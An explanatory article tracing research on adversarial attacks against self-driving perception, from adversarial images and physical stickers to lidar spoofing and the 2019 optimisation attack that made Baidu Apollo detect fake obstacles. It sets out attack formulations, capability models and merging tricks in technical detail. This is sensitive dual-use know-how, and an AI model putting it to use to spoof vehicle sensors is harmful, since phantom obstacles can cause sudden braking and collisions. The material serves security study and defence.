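# How optimised sensor inputs make self-driving cars detect objects that are not there

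## How a self-driving car turns sensor readings into objects and decisions

A self-driving car senses the road mostly with cameras, radar and lidar. A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its own laser pulses. Neural networks turn the sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, each with a position and size, and the car uses this list to decide how to steer and brake. Someone who can disturb the readings, for instance by shining a laser at the lidar, may be able to add a nonexistent object to the list.

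Research on such attacks draws on two fields. Sensor security contributes spoofing, which means sending a sensor false signals of the kind it expects, so that it records them as real. Adversarial machine learning studies inputs designed to make a network err. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) combined the two for lidar in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They described mathematically which changes a laser could make to the sensor's data, then had a computer search for one that made the car's software report an obstacle. An object that the software reports where there is nothing is a fake object, which papers also call a phantom, a ghost or a spoofed obstacle.

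### The driving pipeline

Most of this research assumes a modular driving system, in which separate programs each do one job and pass the result on. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five modules: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a shift towards end-to-end systems, in which one network maps sensor input directly to steering and acceleration. Tesla made that change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Its robotaxis carry only cameras, while Waymo's combine cameras, lidar and radar. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks that covers 121 papers in detail, treats the modular design as standard and excludes end-to-end driving, so it is an open question how far the findings apply to end-to-end systems.

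Suppose a car with modular driving software is moving slowly through traffic and a van has stopped five metres ahead. Information about the van has to pass through every module before the car brakes.

### Timing an echo

The lidar fires a short laser pulse at the van and measures the time until the light comes back. The light travels out and back, so the distance is half the round trip:

d = ct / 2

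Here t is the measured time and c is the speed of light, about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. An echo after 33 nanoseconds means a surface 5 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, calls this direct timing of short pulses the most popular method in use. In the common design that Guo analyses, the receiver registers an arrival when the incoming signal rises above a set level, five times the background noise. The formula gives the same distance for a given arrival time whoever sent the pulse. Even without an attacker, strong sunlight and the beams of other lidars can interfere with the returning signal, according to Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020) in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*.

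Each echo gives one point, so the lidar repeats the measurement in many directions to cover the scene. The Velodyne VLP-16, the sensor in Cao and colleagues' experiments, stacks 16 lasers at vertical steps of 2 degrees and spins them through a full circle, with a horizontal step between 0.1 and 0.4 degrees. These angles put neighbouring scan lines about 17 centimetres apart at five metres, where the back of the van returns several hundred echoes. At fifty metres the lines are 1.75 metres apart, and the same van may return a single row of about ten echoes.

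One lidar scan produces a point cloud, a table with one row per echo and four numbers in each row: three coordinates and the intensity, or brightness, of the returning light. The points give precise distances, but they are scattered, with gaps between them, and the order of the rows has no meaning. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 survey, describes point clouds as sparse and irregular and notes that they need specially designed networks. In a camera image, pixels fill a fixed grid, so every pixel has known neighbours, but no pixel records a distance. Li and Ibanez-Guzman rate cameras poor at estimating distance and lidars unsatisfying at recognising what an object is. These different weaknesses are the usual argument for sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into one account of the scene.

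### Three ways to feed points to a network

Before a network can use the point cloud, fixed steps have to turn it into numbers in a suitable arrangement. This is pre-processing, and it matters to an attacker because a false echo only has an effect through whatever pre-processing makes of it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, sort the leading object detectors of the time into three classes according to how they handle the points. (An object detector is the network, with the steps around it, that turns sensor data into labelled boxes around objects.)

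The oldest trick is to turn the problem back into an image. A bird's-eye-view detector lays a flat grid over the road and drops each point into the cell beneath it, whatever its height. In the notation of *3D Point Cloud Processing and Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), cell (i, j) collects every point (x, y, z) with

(i − 1)h ≤ x < ih and (j − 1)w ≤ y < jw

where h and w are the sides of a cell. With cells 25 centimetres square, a point on the van 5.1 metres ahead and 0.6 metres to the left lands in cell (21, 3). The software then describes each cell by a few figures, such as the height of its highest point or simply whether it holds any point at all, and the resulting grid goes into the same kind of network that processes photographs. (Baidu Apollo, the open-source driving system that Cao and colleagues attacked, works like this with its own set of figures.) An object keeps the same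 size in the grid however far away it is, which makes learning easier. In exchange, most cells are empty, small objects lose detail, and the grid gives the network no means of reasoning about occlusion, the hiding of one object by another that stands between it and the sensor.

Voxel-based detectors divide the space into small boxes, called voxels, or vertical columns, called pillars. They differ from plain-grid detectors mostly in that a small network learns from training data how to summarise the points in each voxel, whereas the bird's-eye detectors that Sun and colleagues describe use figures chosen by an engineer. VoxelNet introduced the approach. PointPillars, a faster version that uses pillars, is the detector in Autoware, another driving platform.

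Point-wise detectors work directly on the points instead of a grid. PointRCNN, the example that Sun and colleagues use, has two stages. In the first, the network proposes regions that may contain an object, and in the second, it adjusts a box around each proposal and classifies the object. *Simulation-Based Performance Evaluation of 3D Object Detection Methods with Deep Learning* (2025) rates point-wise and voxel methods, which keep the data in three dimensions, as computationally heavier than methods that flatten the cloud to two. This constrains the design because a car has to finish the whole job many times a second.

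*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) divides detectors into six families rather than three, including range-based detectors, which arrange the echoes as they appear from the lidar's position, and hybrids that combine points and voxels. But the three classes cover the detectors in most of the early attack papers.

### From scores to a stopped car

A network outputs scores rather than a label such as "van". For each cell, a bird's-eye detector estimates the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, where the centre of that obstacle lies and what type it is. The probability is almost never exactly zero, and a bush or a patch of kerb may get a modest score. If the software treated every non-zero score as an obstacle, the car could not move, so the detector needs a threshold below which it discards a cell.

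The cell outputs also need grouping, because the van covers dozens of cells and the planner should receive one van. Post-processing links neighbouring cells whose outputs point to the same centre, then draws a box around the points in the group. In Apollo, at the default settings Cao and colleagues examined, a cell has to score above 0.5 to enter a group, and a group has to average above 0.1 on a separate confidence score to be kept. Detectors that propose whole boxes can produce several overlapping boxes for one van, so they too keep only the candidates that score well.

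Lowering the threshold catches more faint or distant objects but also lets through more false ones. The threshold makes an attacker's task considerably easier, because the false points only have to push the right scores past the cut-off in cells that the software will then group. The points don't have to look like a van to a person.

Kapse notes that detectors typically pass on only a box and a class label. Kapse lists this loss of context as a weakness of modular systems, along with the tendency of an error in one module to spread through later ones. A planner that receives a box five metres ahead has no access to the echoes that produced it.

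The tracker then links detections across successive scans into objects with a history. It also estimates each object's speed from how far the object moves between scans, because a pulsed lidar does not measure speed directly. The prediction module extends each track several seconds into the future. The planner chooses a path and a speed that avoid the predicted positions, and the control module turns that choice into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The van's track has zero speed, so its predicted position stays the same and the car stops behind it.

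### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network gives a wrong answer. The usual way to find one is to write the attacker's wish as an optimisation problem. Cao and colleagues quote the version by the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner:

minimise ‖x − x′‖ₚ subject to M(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ X

The original input is x, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and x′ is the altered version. M is the network, and y′ is the answer the attacker wants, such as "speed limit". The double bars give the size of the change, and p sets how that size is measured. With p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance between x and x′, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single pixel. X is the set of valid inputs, which excludes images with pixels brighter than white. The attacker is therefore looking for the smallest change that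 produces the chosen error and keeps the input valid.

The condition M(x′) = y′ is hard to search with because it is either true or false and doesn't measure how close an input is to causing the wanted error. Attackers therefore replace it with an adversarial loss, a number that falls as the network gets closer to that error. For a fake object, a crude loss would be 1 minus the detector's score at the chosen spot.

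Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce such a loss. It computes how a slight increase in each input value would change the loss, shifts all the values a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. It can get stuck where no small change lowers the loss, even though a lower loss is possible.

An attacker altering a photograph usually wants a change too small for a person to notice. This matters much less with lidar because nobody in the car is looking at the point cloud. The main limit is physical, since a laser can add only a limited number of points, and only in some places. The attack capability is the set of changes that a given attacker can physically produce, and it replaces the size of the change in the formula above.

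### What attackers know and what they want

Computing a gradient requires knowledge of the network's internals. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attack as one with little or none, though a black-box attacker may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. White-box access is a strong assumption, and they justify studying it as a test against the worst case. Researchers disagree about whether it is realistic for cars. Cao and colleagues argued that an attacker could reverse-engineer the software. Sun and colleagues answered that very few companies publish their perception systems, and designed an attack that doesn't require knowledge of the network's internals. In *On the Realism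 of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) use "white-box" differently, to describe an attacker who knows the lidar's scan pattern, which is knowledge of the sensor rather than the network.

Sato and colleagues also separate attacks by their goal. An injection attack adds false measurements so that the detector reports a fake object. A removal attack deletes or hides measurements so that the detector misses a real object. For both, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the detector makes the intended error. Zhang and colleagues warn that success against one component does not guarantee harm to the whole system, since the error still has to persist through fusion and the later modules.

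Removal is dangerous because the car may drive into something. Injection is also dangerous, though it seems milder because a cautious driver brakes when in doubt. If the car brakes for an object that isn't there, drivers behind it see an empty road ahead and have no reason to expect a stop. In one of the two scenarios Cao and colleagues tested, a moving car brakes suddenly, which may injure its passengers or cause a rear-end collision.

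Evidence from ordinary operation makes the worry plausible. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into the robotaxi company Zoox over sudden, unexpected braking. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) records four crashes and three injuries in a fleet of 258 vehicles. The cars were reacting to real road users. According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2025), they could brake hard when, for example, a motorcyclist came up fast from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. The case is therefore evidence of what hard braking can lead to, but not of how easily an attacker could cause it.

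In the other scenario that Cao and colleagues tested, a car is waiting at a red light and a fake object keeps it from ever setting off. NHTSA has reviewed cases in which robotaxis from another company, Cruise, became immobilised. It judged that the risk depended heavily on where the vehicle had stopped, and none of the incidents it reviewed had resulted in a crash or an injury.

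## 2013 to 2018: Adversarial images, printed stickers and the first false laser echoes

Until 2019, the two fields behind the lidar attacks developed separately. Machine-learning researchers first edited image files and later put printed objects in front of cameras, while security researchers shone lasers at lidars to see what the sensors would record.

### The smallest change that fools a network

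Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choice, and they found a barely visible one for every image and every network they tried. Until then, it had seemed safe to assume that a network that recognises a photograph will also recognise a copy with changes too small for a person to notice. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

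Random noise does far less damage than changes computed to fool the network, even when the noise is much larger. On handwritten digits, computed changes with a typical size of 0.06 (on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled about half of them correctly.

Some of these changes also fooled networks they were not computed for. One small network misclassified 20% of the digit images altered to fool another small network of a different size, while stronger random noise caused no errors. A black-box attacker can therefore run the search on their own network and hope that the result transfers. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a review of the following decade, Yan and Yin (2025) still call the weakness a huge risk for automated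 driving.

### Why the choice of loss matters

To give gradient descent something to follow, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the condition M(x′) = y′ with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the network gives the wanted answer. They then added it to the size of the change:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ₚ + c · f(x′) subject to x′ ∈ X

The constant c sets how much weight the wrong answer gets relative to the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues had already minimised a similar sum, with a standard training loss in place of f. Carlini and Wagner added a comparison of seven versions of f. The best version found changes about a third as large as those found by the worst, which was cross-entropy, the training loss that earlier papers had mostly recommended.

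Their best version uses the raw scores Z that a network computes for each label before it turns them into probabilities:

f(x′) = max(0, highest Z(x′) among the other labels − Z(x′) for y′)

The value f measures how far the wanted label's score trails that of its strongest rival. Suppose there are two labels and the wanted one trails by 14. If a small change to the image cuts the gap to 13, f falls by a full point, but the wanted label's probability rises only from about 0.8 to 2.3 millionths, so a search guided by the probability has almost nothing to follow.

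A very large c can compensate for this, and for one of the probability-based losses the average value that worked was about a million. But the slope steepens quickly once the image begins to change. With the same c, f then far outweighs the other term, and the search follows whichever change lowers f fastest, regardless of its size. A loss of "1 minus the score", the crude example given earlier for a fake object, has the same defect.

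Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network to resist adversarial examples, had seemed effective because the attacks used to test it were weaker. It had cut their success rate from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time. The two researchers also ran their search from several random starting points, which made it less likely to get stuck on a poor solution.

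### Surviving the camera

In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a network mislabel photographs by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is one brightness step out of 255. This attack requires editing the image file, but a car's camera takes its own pictures, and such a small change would probably not survive printing, let alone a new viewing angle. Early tests with printed images had worked when the camera faced the page almost squarely, but slight shifts often undid the effect.

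Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, presented the first general way round this, which they called expectation over transformation. The attacker no longer looks for an input that fools the network once. The search looks for one that fools it on average, over all the things that might happen between the object and the network:

maximise E[log P(y′ | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

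Here t is a transformation, such as a rotation by ten degrees combined with slight darkening, and t(x′) is the altered input as the network receives it. P is the probability the network gives to the wanted label y′, and E is the average over a chosen range of transformations. The second term measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same transformation, and λ sets the weight of that difference.

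The attacker first chooses a range of transformations, such as rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original. The computer draws some of these at random, applies them to the current x′ and estimates the average. It then works backwards through the transformations to find how each part of x′ should change, adjusts x′ slightly and repeats the process with a new random set. Patterns that work from only one angle score poorly on average, so over many rounds the search moves towards patterns that work from most angles.

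For solid objects, x is the surface colouring, and t renders the coloured object from a random viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with the computed colours and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and "baseball" in 10. In simulation, it gave 200 such objects the target label from 83.4% of viewpoints on average, and gave 1,000 flat images the target label in 96.4% of random transformations.

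The method is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, and a wider range generally requires a more conspicuous change. For the printed objects, the farthest camera position in the search was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, whereas a car's distance from a sign changes by a factor of six as it approaches from 30 metres to 5.

### From naming a picture to finding an object

The turtle fooled a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture. A car needs a detector, and it wasn't obvious that the technique would carry over. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that stop signs designed to fool a classifier did not fool two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The classifier had received each sign already cropped and resized, whereas a detector has to find the sign itself. The box it draws around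 the sign varies in position, which tends to disrupt a finely tuned pattern. That December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), including with physical objects, but the changes had to be large.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used the detector YOLO v2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. The network divides a camera image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software multiplies the confidence by the highest class probability and discards the box if the product is below a threshold, which was 0.1 in these experiments.

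Fooling a detector requires control of both the label and the confidence that an object is present, whereas a classifier's input is presumed to contain an object, so an attacker only has to change the label. As the camera moves, the object also shifts from one grid cell to another, which changes the network weights involved in detecting it. In Eykholt and colleagues' first trials, the patterns stopped working when the object moved from its original position in the image. The researchers therefore placed and rotated the object at random in every round of their later searches, much as in expectation over transformation. They also favoured smooth patterns in printable colours.

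Hiding a real stop sign means pushing the stop-sign score down in every box, so the loss for that attack is the highest such score anywhere in the image. A fake sign needs only one box to get through. For this "creation attack", the search has two stages:

1. raise P_box until P_box > 0.2
2. then raise P_sign

P_box is the confidence that the box contains any object, and P_sign is the probability that the object is a stop sign. Once the confidence has passed 0.2, a sign probability above 0.5 lifts the product over the threshold of 0.1 and the detection stands. (The equation printed in the paper has the sign probability count before the box passes 0.2 instead of after, but the accompanying text gives the order shown here.)

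Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of the resulting sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (about 3 metres). YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. How well the stickers worked depended on their size, their surroundings and the movement of the camera. The researchers called these results preliminary and had spent much less time on them than on hiding real signs. Hiding worked in 85% of frames indoors and 63.5% to 72.5% outdoors. When they ran the videos of the hidden signs through Faster R-CNN, which they hadn't used to design the attack, the outdoor rate fell to 40.2% for a full poster and 18.9% for stickers.

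Eykholt and colleagues expected a real car to act on what the detector reports in most frames, so the best of these videos, at 79%, might have affected one and the worst, at 25%, probably wouldn't have. They tested only the detector and left its effect on a complete driving system open. Still, the sticker was a physical fake object in the same sense as those in the later lidar work, because the detector reported a road sign where people would see harmless decoration.

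### The first false laser echoes

Lidar spoofing corrupts the sensor's measurement, whereas a camera records an adversarial sticker correctly and the network then misinterprets it. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) describes spoofing tests on the ibeo LUX 3, a lidar with four scan lines and a range of up to 200 metres. After each pulse, this lidar detects echoes for 1.33 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 200 metres and back. A copied pulse that arrives within that time registers as an echo, and the later it arrives, the farther away the false surface appears.

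The lidar stood indoors, facing a wall one metre away. In one experiment it recorded false echoes at 20 and 50 metres. In another it recorded copies of the wall at 40, 50 and 70 metres. Petit and colleagues could move a copy nearer or farther by changing the timing. The real wall stayed in the data because the ibeo can register up to three echoes from one pulse, and it recorded the copies as second and third echoes.

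This lidar also came with its own tracking software, which grouped the false points into objects and labelled them "Unknown big", and occasionally "Car". But the software couldn't track them. It gave one false wall three identity numbers in less than half a second because it kept registering the wall as a new object. A planner that relies on an object's history and speed would have had little information to work with.

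Petit and colleagues never produced a false echo nearer than 20 metres. They attributed this to a 64-nanosecond delay in their equipment, although by the formula d = ct / 2 such a delay explains only about 10 metres. They argued that at high speed an object 40 metres away would be close enough to cause trouble, but they had no complete driving system to test this on. According to *Researchers dazzle self-driving cars with laser beams* (2015), Petit told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that he could place a fake car "at any location I want", but his team's paper shows only copies of a wall at 20 metres or more, in a laboratory.

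In *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) partly overcame the limit that false points could only appear behind the attacker. Under that limit, the attacker's own vehicle or equipment is always the nearer obstacle, so the victim has more reason to brake for it than for the false points. Shin and colleagues attacked the Velodyne VLP-16, which Cao and colleagues later used. It sends identical pulses at a steady rhythm, so an attacker can predict the next pulse instead of waiting for it. The lidar recorded false points between itself and the attacker, who was 12 metres away.

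The VLP-16 never recorded more than ten false points at a time, all in a single horizontal line about 2 degrees wide. This was probably because it has a narrow field of reception, and a spinning lidar registers incoming light only while it faces the source. The ibeo, which accepts light from a wider angle, had shown false points across roughly 30 degrees. In a separate experiment, Shin and colleagues carried out a removal attack, blinding the VLP-16 in one direction with strong light so that real objects there vanished from its output.

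Shin and colleagues used geometry to defend their ten points. At 55 metres, the braking distance from 60 miles per hour, a line 2 degrees wide spans 1.9 metres, about the width of a car. They argued that a self-driving car would therefore have to brake at once, with no time to check whether the object was real. The comparison is reasonable at that distance, because a real van can return as little as one row of about ten echoes. Ten points are least convincing at close range, where a fake object would be most urgent, because at five metres the line is only 17 centimetres wide and the back of a real van returns several hundred echoes spread over its full height.

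They recommended slightly randomising the timing of the pulses as the most cost-effective defence, since an attacker could then no longer predict when each pulse would fire. The VLP-16, the early-generation lidar used for the 2017 results, doesn't vary its timing, but most of the newer lidars listed in *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) do.

The argument about emergency braking also assumed that a car's software would recognise the false points as an object. Shin and colleagues did not test this, because Velodyne supplied no software that could recognise objects, and they looked at the points only in a viewing program. A neural detector trained on real traffic might well give a thin row of points a low score and discard it. However, image researchers had shown that a network can report an object where people see only a harmless pattern, if someone searches for the right pattern,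 and nobody had yet searched among the patterns a laser can produce. In 2019, after raising the number of false points to about 100, Cao and colleagues still described it as "largely unclear" whether spoofing could put an obstacle in front of a car.

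## 2019: Modelling what an attacker can change in a lidar detector's input

Cao and colleagues studied Apollo, which by then had more than 100 partner companies and production agreements with car makers including Volvo and Ford. They wanted Apollo to detect a nonexistent obstacle about five metres in front of the car, close enough to force an immediate decision. They first repeated the 2017 laser attack with more points, and turned to a mathematical search after all of these attempts failed.

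### The blind trials

Cao and colleagues could produce about 100 false points, spread across all 16 of the VLP-16's scan lines and 8 degrees horizontally. The 2017 attack had filled part of a single line. About 60 of the 2019 points, near the centre of the pattern, appeared reliably. The others were less stable because the false signal was weaker towards the edges.

These measurements were made indoors, so to see what the points would do on a road, Cao and colleagues added them to lidar recordings that Baidu's team had made on streets in Sunnyvale, California. They then ran Apollo's perception software on the altered recordings in three trials, and it detected no false obstacle in any of them. In the first trial they replayed recorded patterns unchanged, both the 2017 ones and their own. In the second they rotated their own pattern to 100 different directions around the car. In the third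 they generated 100 random shapes, with ten points on every scan line at random distances of 4 to 6 metres. Each shape had 160 points, more than their laser could deliver in the laboratory.

Cao and colleagues suggested two reasons. One is that the pattern is narrow, since 8 degrees covers only 70 centimetres at five metres. The other is that the attack can't reach more scan lines on a lidar that has more of them. The Sunnyvale recordings came from the HDL-64E, which scans its 64 lines in about the time the VLP-16 takes to scan 16, and an attacker's laser fires no faster against it. The team's project page, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception* (2019), mentions only the narrow angle.

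Both reasons amount to a real shortage of points. In KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, a car 5 to 8 metres away returns about 2,000 points and fills about 15 degrees, according to Sun and colleagues. But the shortage can't be the whole explanation. Optimised patterns of 60 points or fewer later worked where 160 random points had not, so the arrangement of the points evidently matters a great deal too.

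The trials were also fairly small, and zero successes in 100 random shapes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Some of the 100 directions probably pointed away from the road, where Apollo discards lidar points anyway. The result may not hold for other versions of the software. Sun and colleagues identify the version attacked in 2019 as Apollo 2.5. When they tried unoptimised patterns on Apollo 5.0 a year later, the patterns worked much better than on the two other detectors they tested. They took this as a sign that bird's-eye-view features are less robust. However, their equipment could by then place up to 200 points, so the extra points, as well as the new network, may have contributed to the change since 2019.

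### The attack as an optimisation problem

Cao and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as:

minimise L_adv(x ⊕ t′; M) subject to t′ ∈ {Φ(T′) | T′ ∈ A} and x = Φ(X)

Capital X and T′ stand for point clouds, and the small letters stand for what the network receives after pre-processing.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | the point cloud the lidar would record without an attack |
| T′ | the false points, as the search has arranged them |
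| A | the attack capability: every arrangement of false points the attacker can produce |
| Φ | Apollo's pre-processing, which turns a point cloud into a grid of numbers |
| x and t′ | the grids that Φ makes from X and from T′ |
| ⊕ | the merging function, which combines the two grids into one |
| M | Apollo's neural network |
| L_adv | the adversarial loss, which falls as M comes closer to reporting an obstacle at the chosen spot |

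The attacker searches A, the set of false-point patterns they can produce, for the one that gives the lowest loss after pre-processing and merging with the real scene. The only constraint is that the pattern belongs to A, as the size of the change is no longer limited.

In an image attack, the equivalents of A, Φ and ⊕ are usually simple. The attacker can alter any pixel, the network receives the pixels more or less unchanged, and the change is combined with the picture by ordinary addition. For the lidar attack, Cao and colleagues had to measure A and then find usable formulas for Φ and ⊕.

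### The capability set A

Cao and colleagues described A, the changes an attacker can make, by the number of false points and where they can be placed. They set the maximum number at 60, which their equipment could produce reliably, and also studied 20 and 40 to represent weaker attackers. They noted that better equipment could raise the maximum, and in later work it did.

An attacker can change the position of a false point in three ways:

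- distance, by moving the point nearer or farther along the straight line from the lidar (Δr)
- height, by moving the point from one scan line to another (Δh)
- azimuth, the horizontal direction, by turning the point around the lidar (Δθ)

The attacker can vary the azimuth by 8 degrees without moving, and can reach any direction by moving around the car.

If each of 60 points could move freely, the search would have 180 coordinates to adjust. Cao and colleagues instead took a pattern T that they had recorded in the laboratory and moved it as a whole. This leaves three numbers to adjust and keeps the shape close to one that a real laser has produced. But this method also excludes many patterns that the laser could produce, including most of the random shapes from the blind trials, in which every point had its own distance. They acknowledged that they had used only a subset of A, so their success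 rates may understate what the same equipment can do.

### From points to a grid

Apollo's pre-processing Φ first converts the points to a common coordinate system, then uses a detailed map to remove points that lie off the road, such as those on buildings and trees. Neither step hinders the attacker, because the false points go through the same conversion as the real ones and the attacker wants them on the road.

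The last step builds the bird's-eye grid. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, the documentation for this part of the software, the grid has 512 by 512 cells and extends 60 metres from the lidar in each direction. It is therefore 120 metres across, and each cell is about 23 centimetres wide. For every cell, Apollo computes eight features:

- the greatest height of any point in the cell
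- the intensity of that highest point
- the mean height of the points
- their mean intensity
- the number of points
- the direction of the cell's centre from the lidar
- the distance of the cell's centre from the lidar
- whether the cell contains any points (1 or 0)

The complete input has about 2.1 million numbers, and an attacker can change very few of them. A false pattern 70 centimetres wide covers about three cells across. In those cells, direction and distance are fixed and the last feature follows from the number of points, so the attacker can influence five features per cell.

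Hand-made summaries like these were the usual way of preparing lidar data at the time. *PointPillars* (Lang, 2019) described them as a common workaround for the bird's-eye view being mostly empty, and warned that they may not suit a new sensor arrangement without considerable engineering. They also discard most of the lidar's height information. The network receives the top and average height of each column of points, but not the arrangement of the points in between.

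### Merging real and false points

The false points usually land in cells that already contain real ones, such as echoes from the road surface. Adding the two grids together, as an image attack adds its change to the picture, therefore gives wrong values for most features.

Suppose a cell contains three real points with a mean height of 0.1 metres, and the attacker adds two false points with a mean height of 1.1 metres. The cell now has five points, so for this feature addition works. Adding the mean heights would give 1.2 metres, which is higher than either group. The correct mean weights each group by its number of points:

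(3 × 0.1 + 2 × 1.1) / (3 + 2) = 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 metres

The table continues the example with invented values for the other features.

| Feature | Real points | False points | Plain sum | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean height (m) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Greatest height (m) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Mean intensity | 20 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Intensity of highest point | 25 | 80 | 105 | 80 |
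| Contains points | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance of cell (m) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 5.1 |

The merging function ⊕ computes the values in the last column. It adds the point counts, takes weighted averages of the mean heights and mean intensities, and keeps the larger of the two maximum heights. It takes the intensity of the highest point from whichever group contains that point. The network receives the result, x′ = x ⊕ t′, as its altered input.

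These rules keep every real point, which is a simplification. A lidar that reports only one echo per pulse would have to drop a real echo whenever it recorded a false one in the same direction. The error is probably small relative to the thousands of real points in a scan, but it occurs in the cells the attacker targets.

### Why the sorting step blocks gradient descent

A program could avoid the merging function by adding the false points to the real point cloud and running Φ on all of them again. This would be exact, but gradient descent could not use it. Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when a false point moves slightly, and a slight move usually leaves the point in the same cell, so the count stays the same and the slope is zero. When the point does cross into another cell, the count in the old cell abruptly drops by one and the count in the new cell rises by one.

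Cao and colleagues got round this by running Φ on the recorded pattern once, which gives a grid t = Φ(T), and then moving the grid instead of the points. The technique is the one that image software uses to rotate a photograph. For each cell i of the new grid, the program works out which position (u_i, v_i) in the old grid would end up there. That position usually falls between cell centres, so the program blends the four nearest cells:

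t′(i) = Σ t(q) · (1 − |u_i − u_q|) · (1 − |v_i − v_q|)

The sum runs over those four cells q, with distances measured in cell widths. Cells whose centres are closer to (u_i, v_i) get more weight. This is called bilinear interpolation.

For example, a cell might contain four false points and have empty cells on either side. If the pattern shifts by a quarter of a cell, interpolation assigns three points to the old cell and one to its neighbour. If it shifts by another hundredth of a cell, the counts become 2.96 and 1.04. A count of 2.96 points is physically meaningless, but it changes smoothly with the shift, so the program can calculate how the shift affects the loss.

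Interpolation is less accurate for heights. If the four points have a mean height of 1.1 metres and an empty cell has a height of zero, the same quarter-cell shift gives mean heights of about 0.83 metres in one cell and 0.28 metres in the other, although moving real points sideways would not change their height. The search therefore works on an approximation of Apollo's input, and a pattern that does well there still has to work when reproduced as actual points.

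In July 2019, Cao, Xiao and colleagues, from the same group, dealt with the problem in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* by approximating Φ itself. They computed the shapes of solid objects that Apollo would miss or mislabel. They let each point count partly towards the eight nearest cells of a three-dimensional grid, so the number of points in a cell changes gradually as a point moves. With simple weights, a point a quarter of a cell off-centre in all three directions adds only 0.42 to its own cell, where Apollo would count 1. These errors made it harder to find shapes that also worked on the real software. They therefore used a steeper weighting curve, which comes closer to Apollo's all-or-nothing count but leaves less slope to guide the search. One object computed this way went undetected at all nine positions they tested, both in the approximation and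 in Apollo itself.

This approximation of Φ lets each point move separately, which is necessary when the search reshapes an object. Shifting a finished grid is simpler for a recorded laser pattern that moves as a whole.

### Three numbers that move the pattern

The search for a laser pattern adjusts a rotation θ, which changes the azimuth, a shift τₓ, which changes the distance, and a height factor s_h. (One sentence in the paper swaps the roles of θ and τₓ, but the measurements and the final equation are consistent with the roles given here, and Sun and colleagues also agree with them.) On the grid, θ and τₓ determine which old position supplies the values for each new cell, and s_h multiplies the features that contain heights.

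Once the search has settled on values for the three numbers, the attacker needs real points again. Cao and colleagues apply the same values to every point of the recorded pattern. If a point has coordinates w_x ahead of the lidar, w_y to the left and w_z in height, its new coordinates are:

w_x′ = w_x cos θ − w_y sin θ + τₓ

w_y′ = w_x sin θ + w_y cos θ

w_z′ = s_h · w_z

The intensity stays the same. For example, a false point might start 8 metres ahead, 0.2 metres to the left and 0.5 metres high. A rotation of 3 degrees, a shift of −3 metres and a height factor of 1.2 move it to 4.98 metres ahead, 0.62 metres to the left and 0.6 metres high. Adding all the moved points to the original point cloud X gives the falsified scan.

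A single shift is enough because Cao and colleagues first align the pattern with the forward axis, so changing its distance doesn't move it sideways. They also considered a factor for the pattern's overall size, but dropped it because they regarded it as equivalent to the shift.

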